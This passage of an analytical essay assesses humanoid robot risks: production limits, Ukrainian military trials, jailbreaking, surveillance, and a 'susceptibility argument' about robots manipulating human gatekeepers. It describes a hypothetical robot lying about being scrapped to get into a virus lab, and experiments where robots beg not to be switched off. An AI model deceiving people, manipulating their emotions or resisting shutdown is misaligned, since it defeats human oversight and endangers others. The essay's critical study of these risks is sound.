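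Reliable production figures are harder to find than ambitious plans. Cotra says only that companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. Alleyne's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027* reported in December 2025 that Foundation intended to build 50,000 of its Phantom robots by the end of 2027. Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* gives the company's goal as at least 40,000 a year by the same date, with a long-term cost of less than $20,000 each. If Foundation met this goal and then doubled its output every year, it would take about 11 more years to reach 100 million a year. At $20,000 each, that year's robots would cost $2 trillion, or around 2 per cent of the world's annual economic output. Foundation has not yet shown that it can meet the goal, so the goal is better evidence of the company's ambitions than of the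 trend in production.

Production of some goods has grown in this way, and Cotra mentions solar panels and batteries. Lee agrees that once production of a useful machine takes off, its cost tends to fall by a predictable amount with each doubling. But he objects that the calculation ignores how long each robot works before it breaks. His example is a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If nobody could repair such robots, factories making 100 million a year would keep fewer than two million working at any one time. If each robot lasted ten years, the same factories would eventually keep a billion working. Durability could therefore affect the number of working robots more than several years of doubling production.

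Weak demand could also stop the growth. Output doubles only while customers want twice as many robots as the year before, and many would get better value from machines bolted to the floor. Lee regards humanoids as "a canary in the coal mine" for this reason. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role. Rapid growth in cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him he was wrong, even if they weren't especially skilful.

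### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Robots have improved fastest at moving about. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that embodied AI systems had recently completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little preparation. In Beijing's 2026 half-marathon, the fastest humanoid reportedly finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, an average of about 25 kilometres an hour. The human record is around 57 minutes. But a finishing time doesn't show how much help a robot had from its crew or how many others broke down, and it is little evidence that the winner could do a manual task such as changing a fuse. Lee explains that dancing and other large movements are fairly easy for robots because they are "just physics", whereas picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

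#### Rodney Brooks's objection about touch

The human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Collier brings up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks on how much human skill depends on touch. As she understands his argument, engineers lack sensors that could record the signals people rely on when they use their hands, so they can't collect the data to train a robot to do the same. A video of someone picking up an egg, for example, shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Lee also associates Brooks with a warning that humanoids can lose their balance when they make a mistake, fall over and hurt people.

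One reply is that a robot doesn't have to sense things the way a person does. Collier has seen people compare the problem with self-driving cars. Their cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but the cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robotic hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Perlo and colleagues report progress in touch sensing and say that shared datasets are easing the general shortage of physical training data. Together, these points make it risky to assume that touch will remain a barrier, though neither shows that a robot hand can match a human one.

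Cotra suspects that the main problem is the robots' "brains" rather than their bodies. If so, better software could suddenly make existing machines much more useful, even without better hands. She would like to know whether someone could already build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. Lee himself suggests redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs for clumsy robots. That might work in factories, but the robot electrician would still have to handle small screws in old houses.

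#### Battery life and repair

A human body can work in a wide range of conditions for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee contrasts this with a hypothetical prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but they can't build one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Steel and plastic may have similar limits as materials for an artificial hand.

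Foundation's robots still need much work. The current model, Phantom MK-1, has no battery and can't operate in harsh weather, according to The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?*. Pathak says its successor will withstand bad weather, get up after a fall and run for about six hours. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti već se testiraju u Ukrajini, naoružane verzije moguće do 2027* gives the new battery's capacity as 3 kilowatt-hours and the robot's maximum load as about 80 kilograms, nearly three times what the first model could carry. Three kilowatt-hours is roughly the energy in the food a man eats in a day. The robot would use it up in about six hours and then need a working power supply.

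#### Trials in Ukraine

Foundation has tested Phantom in Ukraine, though not in combat. According to Bug, the robots moved supplies, carried out reconnaissance, mapped the insides of buildings and helped inspect and secure them. Pathak expects to begin testing them as weapons in 2027. *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the trials as a hazard because they could plausibly lead to injuries but nobody has reported any.

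Other kinds of robot are already fighting in Ukraine. Gizmodo's *Zelenskyy says drones are the future of war* describes how a Ukrainian brigade used dozens of land and aerial drones to capture a position north of Kharkiv in December 2025. RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026) quotes Robert Tollast, a researcher on land warfare, who thinks a battle between robots is only "a matter of time". The use of these machines supports Pathak's view that an attacker would have better options than a humanoid. Ben-Gurion University, whose robotics laboratory works with a humanoid called the G1, says that today's models "remain far from autonomous world domination".

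No treaty deals specifically with humanoid or autonomous robots in war, so they come under the existing rules, which require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants a binding ban by the end of 2026 on weapons that operate without human control. Pathak sees no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones and other precision weapons already in use. The danger to civilians depends more on who or what chooses the target than on whether the weapon is humanoid.

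### Injury, hijacking and surveillance

Robots can injure people without being human-level or having any hostile purpose. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, though the rise could have more than one cause, including faster work. A robot might put a full glass of milk on a sloping table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide off and break. A group of stuck robots might run someone over while maneuvering to get free. Developers often train robots in computer simulations, and a robot that is safe in simulation may encounter something in a real kitchen that the simulation left out.

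Attackers can also exploit these systems, through jailbreaking and other methods. Many newer robots use a single AI model that turns images and instructions into movements. An attacker might therefore be able to mislead such a robot through images as well as words. Perlo and colleagues warn that defences designed for text or images alone might not account for the dangerous movements that result.

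Robots in homes and public places also collect a lot of information. Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot can follow someone from room to room while recording sound and pictures. Researchers have already got commercial robots to disclose confidential company information with simple requests. Perlo and colleagues fear that governments or companies could use robots' data to watch individuals around the clock and suppress dissent. Such surveillance would put pressure on people who might otherwise resist a government, even if the robots never used force.

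Perlo and colleagues examined policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found that rules written for industrial robots and self-driving cars don't fully cover these risks. They recommend compulsory testing and certification, and clearer rules about who pays when a robot causes harm. If a highly autonomous robot surgeon removed a healthy organ by mistake, for example, it might be unclear whether the patient should sue the hospital, the manufacturer or the software developer.

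Critics often object that debates about extinction distract from harms like these. Injured workers and people under surveillance need help now, while extinction by robots may never happen. Politicians have limited time, and a company may find it easier to discuss a distant catastrophe than to pay for an accident in its warehouse.

This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it doesn't rule out the larger danger. The two concerns share some remedies. Better protection against hijacking would make a robot safer for the people around it and harder for an attacker to use as part of a larger force. Records of which robots exist and who controls them would help investigators study accidents and help governments notice a dangerous build-up. Other measures address only one of the concerns. For example, a test of whether a robot can carry a glass of milk safely can't be used to assess a program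 that hires people by email.

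## The argument from emotional decision-making

According to the susceptibility argument, a robot might win over human gatekeepers through their feelings. Gatekeepers are people whose decision can prevent a system from causing harm, and whose job includes refusing. One example is a night guard who knows that his laboratory holds dangerous viruses, and another is an officer who has to confirm a missile attack before anyone retaliates. A program can get a warehouse by paying rent, but money would be less useful for persuading people like these.

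### Scheutz and the one-way bond

Scheutz made an unusually strong version of the argument in 2009, writing that social robots might "possibly completely destroy human societies". By social robots he meant machines that deal with people personally, from toys and housekeepers to companions and sex robots. Those in homes at the time, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the robot dog Aibo, were very simple. But they could learn a little from experience and choose what to do next, and Scheutz thought this was already enough for owners to treat them as agents.

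Scheutz traces the danger to how human emotions evolved. People developed affection, trust and sympathy in relationships where the other side had these feelings too. A woman who grows fond of a neighbour takes a fairly small risk, because the neighbour probably likes her too and would feel guilty about cheating her. She might grow just as fond of a household robot, but it would have no affection or guilt to stop it from taking advantage of her. Scheutz calls such a one-way attachment "unidirectional".

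In Scheutz's example of a hacker who takes over a household robot to sell things, the hacker doesn't have to earn the owner's trust because the owner already trusts the robot. But the only harm is an unwanted purchase. In a one-page abstract from 2009, Scheutz announces an investigation into how robots could destroy societies, but he doesn't explain how such a purchase could lead to a society's collapse. Such a collapse also wouldn't necessarily mean human extinction.

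A chapter by Scheutz with the same title later appeared in an MIT Press volume on robot ethics. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz co-wrote, is more measured and weighs the benefits of attachment against its risks. In the mildest cases it describes, people use the robot less effectively. In more severe ones, the robot might deceive them or influence them without their noticing. The paper recommends rethinking people's relationships with robots to keep the benefits and reduce the harm, whereas in 2009 Scheutz had proposed giving robots feelings of their own.

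Chatbots can also inspire affection, but Scheutz worried about robots in particular. Scheutz and Crowell argue in *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* that people treat a machine differently from a computer or a car if it has a body and makes some of its own decisions. Humans evolved in groups, where they had to guess what others intended from their faces, gestures and posture. Much of this guessing is fast and automatic, so a person may react to a robot's drooping head before considering whether it has feelings, and knowing that it has none might not prevent the reaction. Scheutz and Crowell call it an open question how far people project human characteristics onto robots.

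### The argument in five steps

Scheutz does not break his argument into premises. Written out in full, the susceptibility argument has five steps:

1. Emotion partly drives human decisions, including decisions about safety.
2. A machine's social cues, such as a face, a voice or a plea for help, trigger these emotions even though nothing in the machine need answer them.
3. A human-level robot could use such cues deliberately.
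4. The influence is strong enough to change decisions when the stakes are high.
5. Enough of human safety rests on such decisions.

Therefore, a robot with harmful aims would not need to win by force.

Suppose the robot electrician wants to get into the virus laboratory. It has chatted to the night guard every evening for a year, asked after his children and told him that it dreads being scrapped. One night it tells him that its owners will scrap it in the morning unless it fetches a part from inside. The guard feels sorry for it (step 2), as the robot intended (step 3), and opens the door (step 4). Whether anyone dies depends on whether other locks, alarms and colleagues prevent a pandemic (step 5).

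The argument does not require superhuman ability, because ordinary con artists already make a living by faking love or distress. Step 3 is therefore the easiest step to accept for a robot that matches a competent adult. The robot would not have to understand people well if it could learn by trial and error. Zócalo Public Square's *Why We Should Fear Emotionally Manipulative Robots* predicts that robots will draw bystanders to their side in conflicts and learn which signals work. But the argument does not explain why a robot would have harmful aims.

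Feeling something for a machine does not necessarily mean acting on it, though writers often move from step 2 to step 4 as if it did. A researcher named Carpenter interviewed 22 soldiers who worked with military robots, some of which they had named. According to Engadget's *Who needs friends when robots are this sociable?* (2017), the soldiers described anger, frustration and sadness when a robot was destroyed, but said that losing one had not influenced their decisions. Their account may be wrong, since people often fail to notice what influences them, and soldiers have a professional reason to appear level-headed. Still, the interviews are evidence that people can mourn a machine and continue to treat it as equipment.

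The conclusion also requires all five steps to hold. If each step were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A robot can appeal to people's emotions honestly. If it tells the guard that the laboratory is on fire and someone is trapped inside, he will probably be afraid, and if the story is true, his fear will help him act quickly. This is persuasion because the robot gives him a reason he can weigh, whereas the electrician's invented fear of being scrapped manipulates the guard by exploiting his pity. Emotion does not distinguish persuasion from manipulation, since a manipulator could also use a misleading graph that stirs no feelings.

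Definitions in robotics are often broader. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a web page on human-robot interaction, describes manipulation as influence that is not fully transparent or not fully in line with the user's own deliberation. This includes slowly shaping someone's preferences and making suggestions that serve the robot's manufacturer. The definition is too broad to be much use here, because hardly any conversation is fully transparent and the page lists persuasion as a way to manipulate. The page is more helpful on who is most exposed, such as children and some older people. Critics have described Paro, a robot seal used in dementia care, as emotionally persuasive to the point of manipulation when patients can't fully recognise that it is artificial.

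An experiment by Scheutz and Crowell is a borderline case. Volunteers pretended to be exploring a planet and had three minutes to guide a robot to a place where it could transmit data. After one minute, the robot warned them that its battery was getting low and they had to hurry, and it gave a similar warning a minute later. For some volunteers, its voice also began to sound stressed, and then more stressed.

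This could be called persuasion, because the time limit was real and a tense voice communicates urgency quickly. But the voice also suggested that the robot was afraid, which it wasn't. Scheutz and Crowell consider such displays "to some extent deceptive" and leave open whether robots should use them. One way to judge whether the voice was manipulative is to ask how a volunteer would react on learning how it worked. Someone who had taken it as an alarm would have little to complain about, but someone who had hurried out of pity for the robot might feel used, so the same voice could persuade one person and manipulate another.

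People outside the laboratory face the same danger whether the guard opens the door because of a bad argument or out of love for the robot, but the reason affects how to protect the guard. A colleague can rebut a bad argument, but a guard who has come to love the robot may not want to listen. Requiring two people to agree before opening the door would work in either case, unless the robot had befriended both.

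### Feelings about the choice and moods from elsewhere

The evidence for step 1 comes mostly from psychology experiments that involve no robots. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviews 35 years of this research and concludes that emotions influence decisions "powerfully, predictably, and pervasively". It distinguishes *integral* emotions, which arise from the decision itself, from *incidental* emotions, which are carried over from something unrelated.

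Anxiety about a risky investment is integral, and it may lead the investor to choose something safer. Fear of flying is also integral, but it can lead a person to drive instead, even though driving the same distance is much more likely to kill them. Lerner and colleagues add that once such a feeling is attached to something, it is hard to detach, even when the person knows facts that favor a different choice.

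Incidental emotion is harder to defend as a guide because it has nothing to do with the decision being made. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Johnson and Tversky asked people to read newspaper stories that put them in a good or bad mood, then to estimate how many people die from various causes. Those who had read the unhappy stories gave higher estimates, even for causes of death unlike anything in the story. People are usually unaware that their mood is affecting their judgement in this way.

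Economists have looked for the same effect in whole countries. Stock markets in 26 countries tended to do better on sunny days, and returns fell after a national football team was knocked out of the World Cup. Both findings are correlations, and the sunshine study assumes that good weather makes traders happier, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment with the newspaper stories.

A robot could try to use either kind of emotion. The electrician's story about being scrapped would make the guard feel pity about the decision he faced. The robot might also cheer him up with jokes for an hour and then ask for the key. The story seems more dangerous, because the robot could aim it at one decision, whereas a good mood would affect everything the guard did that evening and might wear off before he reached the door.

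The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed a mechanism that would let a robot influence how people judge danger. They argued that people often judge how risky something is by their overall feeling about it, a shortcut they named the *affect heuristic*. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low. In one experiment, reading that nuclear power had large benefits lowered people's estimates of its risks, although they had learned nothing new about those risks. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) later reviewed how feelings about a choice and unrelated moods combine in such judgements.

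The affect heuristic would help a robot even if it never asked for anything dangerous. Owners who were fond of their robots might judge them safer than they were and see less need for inspections or an off switch. Slovic's experiment supports this only by analogy, because participants rated nuclear power, not a machine that could try to make them like it, and they faced no consequences for a wrong rating on a questionnaire.

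### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that emotion plays a larger part in decisions. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis*, the body's reactions to good and bad outcomes leave a trace in memory. When a similar situation comes up, the trace revives the feeling, which steers the person towards or away from a choice. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as the scientific version of what people call a gut feeling. Damasio located the link between facts and feelings in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower forehead.

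His colleague Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa devised a card game that became the main test of the idea. Players choose cards from four decks, trying to win as much money as they can. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their losses are larger, so anyone who keeps choosing them loses money overall. Nobody tells the players this. Most healthy people gradually learn to prefer C and D, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex go on choosing A and B.

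In an influential 1997 study, Bechara's team measured how much players' skin sweated before each choice. They reported that between the 10th and 50th cards, healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks. On average, players could not express a hunch about the decks until about the 50th card, or explain what was wrong with A and B until about the 80th. The patients with brain damage did not show this pattern. The team concluded that an unconscious bodily signal had guided the healthy players before they knew which decks were bad.

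Critics argued that the players knew more than Bechara's team thought. The team had asked only general questions, such as what the player knew about the game. The psychologists Maia and McClelland asked more specific ones and found that players knew enough to choose well much earlier, before the bodily signal was supposed to appear. But Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so the signal might have come before that knowledge.

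In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) combined the two methods. Thirty-two people, mostly postgraduate students, drew 100 cards each for real money. The researchers stopped the game about every ten cards to ask what the players knew. After about 40 cards, most players knew enough to choose well. Until then, they sweated no more before choosing from the bad decks than from the good ones. Fernie and Tunney point out that in the 1997 study, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was not statistically significant.

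They caution that failing to find a signal does not prove there was none, and that sweating is a crude measure of emotion. Before showing any knowledge of the decks, the players who later did so had also sweated more after losses on the bad decks, which might be an early stage of a somatic marker. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, Damasio's defenders reply that none of the criticisms is fatal and that studies of brain injuries, brain scans and drugs also support the hypothesis. They also object that the critics seem to assume that a somatic marker must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

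The dispute is mainly about whether feeling or knowledge comes first, which matters less for the susceptibility argument than for neuroscience. A robot could exploit a guard's pity just as well if he knew he felt it. A later experiment with the same game, *Performance Under Stress*, is more relevant. Volunteers under stress failed to learn enough about the decks to guide their choices, unlike an unstressed group. This suggests that an emotional state can interfere with conscious learning, which supports step 1 even if Damasio is wrong. However, the participants in these studies were playing a card game for small sums, and had no training for the task or colleagues to consult.

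### Why "emotional" does not mean "irrational"

In the Iowa studies, damage to patients' ability to feel apparently made their decisions worse. Some of them kept choosing the riskier option until they were bankrupt, even though they understood that it was a bad choice. Lerner and colleagues report that changes in the patients' thinking alone cannot explain this. These results are strong evidence against the view, encouraged by much of Western thought, that emotion makes people irrational and that they would be safer if they decided without it.

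Emotion can also give people a reason to act. Anger moves them to resist injustice, and the expectation of regret discourages them from taking excessive risks. In *Emotion and Rationality*, Pham compares the evidence with three conceptions of rationality, which is useful because a person can break a rule of logic and still make a choice that serves them well. But he also finds that moods often distort beliefs and that people mistake the source of their moods.

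#### Stanislav Petrov's gut feeling

The best-known case of a gatekeeper trusting his feelings is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when satellites signalled the launch of five missiles from the United States. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, which might then have launched a nuclear counterattack. He reported a false alarm instead. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

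Petrov insisted until his death in 2017 that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic, according to GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). He had told himself that he would not cause a third world war, and he felt that the people across the ocean were like him and probably didn't want one either. He and his crew had watched American launches for so long that they thought of the Americans as a rival sports team.

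Petrov also had good reasons to doubt the alarm. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that he found it odd for the United States to begin a war with only five missiles, that he didn't entirely trust the newly installed system, and that ground radar had failed to confirm the launches. Shuster (2017) notes in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* that he had helped to design the bunker's equipment. His "funny feeling" may therefore have drawn on years of experience. Nobody can now separate the feeling from the reasons, especially by relying on interviews he gave decades later.

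Petrov told Shuster that he thought the chances of a real attack were 50-50. At those odds, an unemotional calculation might have led to the same decision. If the attack was real, his silence would leave Soviet leaders a few minutes less to retaliate, but if it wasn't, confirming it might start a nuclear war.

Petrov may not have been the only person who could have stopped a war. Russia's mission to the United Nations later said that no one person could have started or prevented one, because a launch needed confirmation from several sources. Others reply that the Soviet leaders of 1983 were obsessed with an American surprise attack and might not have waited for confirmation.

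#### Feelings as evidence that a machine can fake

The susceptibility argument does not require people to be irrational, so it can still work if emotion is often a good guide. Among people, a trembling voice usually comes from someone in real distress, so it makes sense to respond with pity. A robot could produce the same tremble without any distress, and a guard who responded sensibly to it would be wrong. This is a stronger reading of Scheutz's point about mutual relationships, since it explains why a habit that serves people well with each other could fail with machines.

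A robot could also mislead someone who felt nothing. The false evidence Petrov faced was a set of readings on a screen, which did not appeal to his sympathy. An officer who trusted the instruments and ignored his gut feeling might have passed the warning on. A robot that could falsify instruments might find this easier than winning an officer's affection, and human emotion could then be part of the defence.

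### How far emotion can steer a gatekeeper

We can know that emotion affects decisions without being able to predict how. Lerner and colleagues describe experiments in which frightened people judged future events pessimistically, while angry people judged them optimistically, although both emotions are unpleasant. The difference came largely from people's sense of certainty and control. A robot that tried to frighten the guard into opening the door might therefore make him expect the worst and call the police. It would have to arouse the right emotion in the right person, and a human-level robot would sometimes misjudge him, as people do.

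Some people can also correct for their feelings. In one study, people who were good at understanding emotions were less swayed by unrelated anxiety when estimating risk once the researchers told them its source. This is encouraging for training gatekeepers, but the same approach may help less with affection for a robot, which is about the robot itself and has built up over months. Most laboratory experiments are too short to show the effects of a year of evening conversations. The ethics committee of France's national research centre, CNRS (2024), has called for large, long-term studies of how relationships with social robots affect users' attachments and decisions.

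Lerner and colleagues describe research on emotion and decisions as a field in its infancy with few definitive conclusions, but they are confident that emotion does influence decisions. That is enough to establish step 1, because a gatekeeper is a person whose feelings can affect the decision. It supports step 4 much less, because an average shift in volunteers' answers doesn't show how many guards would break a rule they knew to be important.

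One model in the review, by the psychologist Joseph Forgas, predicts that feelings are most likely to influence judgements in complex and unexpected situations. Checking a badge against a list is simple and routine, so a robot would probably have little success swaying a guard through his feelings while he was doing only that. It would have a better chance in an emergency that the list didn't cover, when the guard had to decide for himself.

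## Experiments on how robots move people

Researchers have tested whether robots can sway people by having robots beg, give orders and ask for favours, and recording what people did. The robots were mostly small and far from human-level, but they changed some people's behaviour. Only a few of the experiments involved an appeal to feeling. In the others, people may have gone along with the robot out of deference, habit or curiosity, so the results support the susceptibility argument less than they first appear to.

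### Robots that beg to stay on

An off switch is one of the simplest safeguards on a machine, and two experiments have tested whether a robot can talk people out of using it. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) ran the earlier one at Eindhoven University of Technology. Their paper, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, is named after the song that the computer HAL sings in the film *2001* while an astronaut shuts it down.

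Each volunteer played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat's face that could smile and raise its eyebrows. The robot gave some people clever suggestions and others poor ones. It politely asked some people before making a suggestion, and insisted to others that it was its turn. The instructions warned that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told the volunteers by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot asked whether they were really going to do it. Its voice slowed down as they turned the dial, and sped up again if they turned it back.

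All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, though they seem to have felt something as they did it. Those who had played with the clever, polite version took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for the rude version that gave bad advice. The Californian radio station KAZU (2013) describes people arguing with the robot and apologising to it before switching it off.

Every version of the robot begged, so the experiment can show the effects of manners and intelligence but not of begging. Each version also had only 8 to 11 participants, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care.

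In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) varied whether a robot begged to be left on. At the University of Duisburg-Essen, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao, a plastic humanoid 58 centimetres tall. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions about their tastes. The robot was friendly with about half of them, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and with the rest it only confirmed their answers and moved on. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them, "Please do not switch me off!", and said it was scared it would never get light again.

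Thirteen of these 43 people (30 per cent) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. The difference is too large to put down to chance, although with a group this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 45 per cent. This is better evidence than the delays in Eindhoven, because the plea changed what people decided as well as how long they took.

When the researchers asked all 14 people why they had left the robot on, eight wrote that they had felt sorry for it and six that they hadn't wanted to act against its will. Some gave reasons other than pity: two were curious whether it would keep talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and three said they had been free to choose.

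That freedom may explain why the robot in Duisburg-Essen had more success. The experimenter in Eindhoven had told people to switch the robot off, whereas the voice on the loudspeaker only allowed it. The two studies used different robots and different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but another experiment is consistent with this explanation. In Stanley Milgram's psychology studies of obedience, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version by Bartneck's group in which a robot took the man's place. The volunteers felt uneasy and showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in the matching experiment with a human victim.

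A night guard with standing orders to keep a laboratory locked is in much the same position as the people in Eindhoven. He may pity the robot and still follow his orders. Pity would be more likely to sway him if his orders left the decision to him.

### Why the machine-like robot caused more hesitation

Among the people who switched the robot off, the longest delays came after the machine-like conversation. Horstmann's team had expected people to find the friendly robot harder to switch off.

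| How the robot had talked | Average delay after a plea | Average delay with no plea |
|---|---:|---:|
| Friendly | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Machine-like | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The researchers argue that people hesitated because the plea clashed with the impression they had already formed of the robot. After ten minutes with the impersonal robot, people had to work out why it was suddenly afraid of the dark. People who had heard the friendly robot look forward to its birthday were used to such remarks. On this account, the extra seconds came more from puzzlement than from pity. The other measurements fit this explanation, since people liked the friendly robot better and felt slightly more stress after switching it off, but liking it did not make them wait longer.

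If this is right, a delay is a poor measure of sympathy, which also weakens the Eindhoven result. Bartneck's team took hesitation as a sign that people saw the robot as in some way alive, but some may just have been confused. The averages in the table also leave out everyone who kept the robot on, and the delays after the machine-like robot's plea varied so much that a few very slow people could account for much of the gap.

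The style of conversation had no clear effect on whether people left the robot on. The journalist Houser, in *How machines could manipulate your emotions*, reported that people were more likely to leave it on after the machine-like conversation, but this confuses how long they hesitated with what they decided. She also suggested that people might be largely immune to manipulation by robots if they were prepared for it. The experiment does not support this, because it found no reliable sign that people who had got used to the robot's emotional talk were better at resisting its plea.

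Attitudes made more difference. People who strongly disliked the idea of robots, or had little interest in technology, took about the same time whether or not the robot begged. An employer might therefore do well to choose guards who dislike robots, though this finding, too, is about how long people took and not what they decided.

### Would a ban on human-looking robots help?

Some people who worry about manipulation want to ban robots that nobody could tell apart from a human, and to regulate strictly any robot with a humanlike face, voice and gestures. They argue that people automatically become less wary of someone who looks trustworthy, and that a company could design a robot to look that way. A robot might also copy the exact appearance of a particular person, such as the guard's supervisor, so that it wouldn't need to beg the guard for anything.

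The case against impersonation is good and doesn't depend on these experiments. As a protection against emotional appeals, however, the ban would miss the robots that have actually made them. Nobody could mistake the iCat or the Nao for a person, so both would remain legal. In the Duisburg-Essen study, two or three spoken sentences kept the Nao running. That doesn't show that looks are unimportant, because every participant saw the same robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest repeating the study with robots that look more and less human.

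People also grow fond of machines with no human features, as the soldiers who mourned their military robots did. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020) cites similar evidence of attachment among owners of cleaning robots. Requiring robots to talk like machines might not help much either, given how long people hesitated when a machine-like robot begged.

A rule could instead cover what a robot claims about itself. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, distinguish human likeness from agency, which means having aims of one's own, and from selfhood, which includes feelings and a lasting identity. They propose four levels of deception:

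- At level 0, the machine claims none of these, like an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, though its owner may give it a name anyway.
- At level 1, it has some human features but reminds people that it is just a robot.
- At level 2, it speaks as if it had its own aims and doesn't correct anyone who believes it.
- At level 3, it claims to have emotions, desires or a self.

The Nao's fear of the dark belongs at level 3, whatever its body looks like. Babel and colleagues think level 1 should be the standard for most uses and would allow level 3 only in rare cases, such as a robot trying to talk someone out of suicide. Their scheme is a first draft and would be harder to enforce than a ban on faces. An inspector can see what a robot looks like in a showroom, but would have to check a great many conversations to find out whether it ever pretends to be frightened. A robot that was already breaking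 its owner's rules would presumably break this one too. The rule would be more useful against companies that build such pleas into products to keep customers attached.

### Feelings against evidence in a guessing game

Horstmann's team compared an emotional plea with silence. Two studies at the University of Toronto compared emotional pleas with giving reasons. In the first, *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, Saunderson and Nejat asked 200 people to estimate how many jelly beans were in a jar. Two small robots each suggested a number, using one of ten strategies. These included politeness and insults, according to the university's news site, U of T Engineering. For the logical strategy, the robot pointed repeatedly at the jar and said its computer vision could detect the number. For the emotional one, it clasped its hands to its chest and said it would be happy if the person used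 its guess.

Saunderson had expected the logical strategy to win, but the emotional one came out slightly ahead, and some people responded to it with "oohs" and "awws". The study was exploratory and, with ten strategies to compare, could do little more than pick out promising ones. In *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, Saunderson and Nejat (2022) followed up with a narrower experiment in which one robot used either the emotional or the logical strategy while the other behaved neutrally. The emotional appeal had significantly more influence than either the logical appeal or the neutral behaviour. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than people in the life sciences and humanities, so technical training gave no protection against the robots' influence.

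This is the most direct evidence that a robot can gain more by appealing to feeling than to evidence. But the logical robot only claimed to have counted the beans, and nobody could check whether it had, so the emotional appeal beat an unsupported claim to competence rather than a good argument. A person who has no idea how many beans are in a jar also loses little by pleasing a robot, whereas the night guard would be giving up something he knows is important.

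### Obeying a robot in charge

People may also do what a robot tells them because it seems to be in charge. Cormier, Newman and colleagues, in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, tested this at the University of Manitoba by giving participants a deliberately dull job. They renamed image files by hand on a computer, supposedly to provide data for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they wanted. If someone tried to stop, the experimenter in the room responded with increasingly firm phrases, from a request for more data to a statement that the experiment required them to continue. For half the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the others, it was a Nao robot with a childlike voice, which the researchers introduced as a highly advanced artificial intelligence.

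Two of the researchers say in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that they expected people to ignore the robot. Instead, IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 46 per cent of those working under it kept renaming files until the full 80 minutes were up, even after saying they wanted to quit. Some argued with the robot first. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), another account of the experiment, reports that the robot was still less effective than the actor.

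The robot did not try to arouse pity or affection. One objection is that people were obeying the university rather than the Nao, and Cormier's team accept that participants may have attributed the robot's authority to a person behind it. Later experiments fit this objection. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) found that about half of their participants would continue with a tedious task for a robot. They found no sign that the robot's type of body mattered, or whether people thought it was acting on its own. They suspect that its apparent authority mattered more.

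The objection matters less for safety than for psychology, because the security breach is the same whether a guard opens the door out of feeling for the robot or because he thinks his employer sent it. But the objection does change the remedy. Teaching the second guard to distrust his feelings would not help. He would need a way to check where the robot's orders came from.

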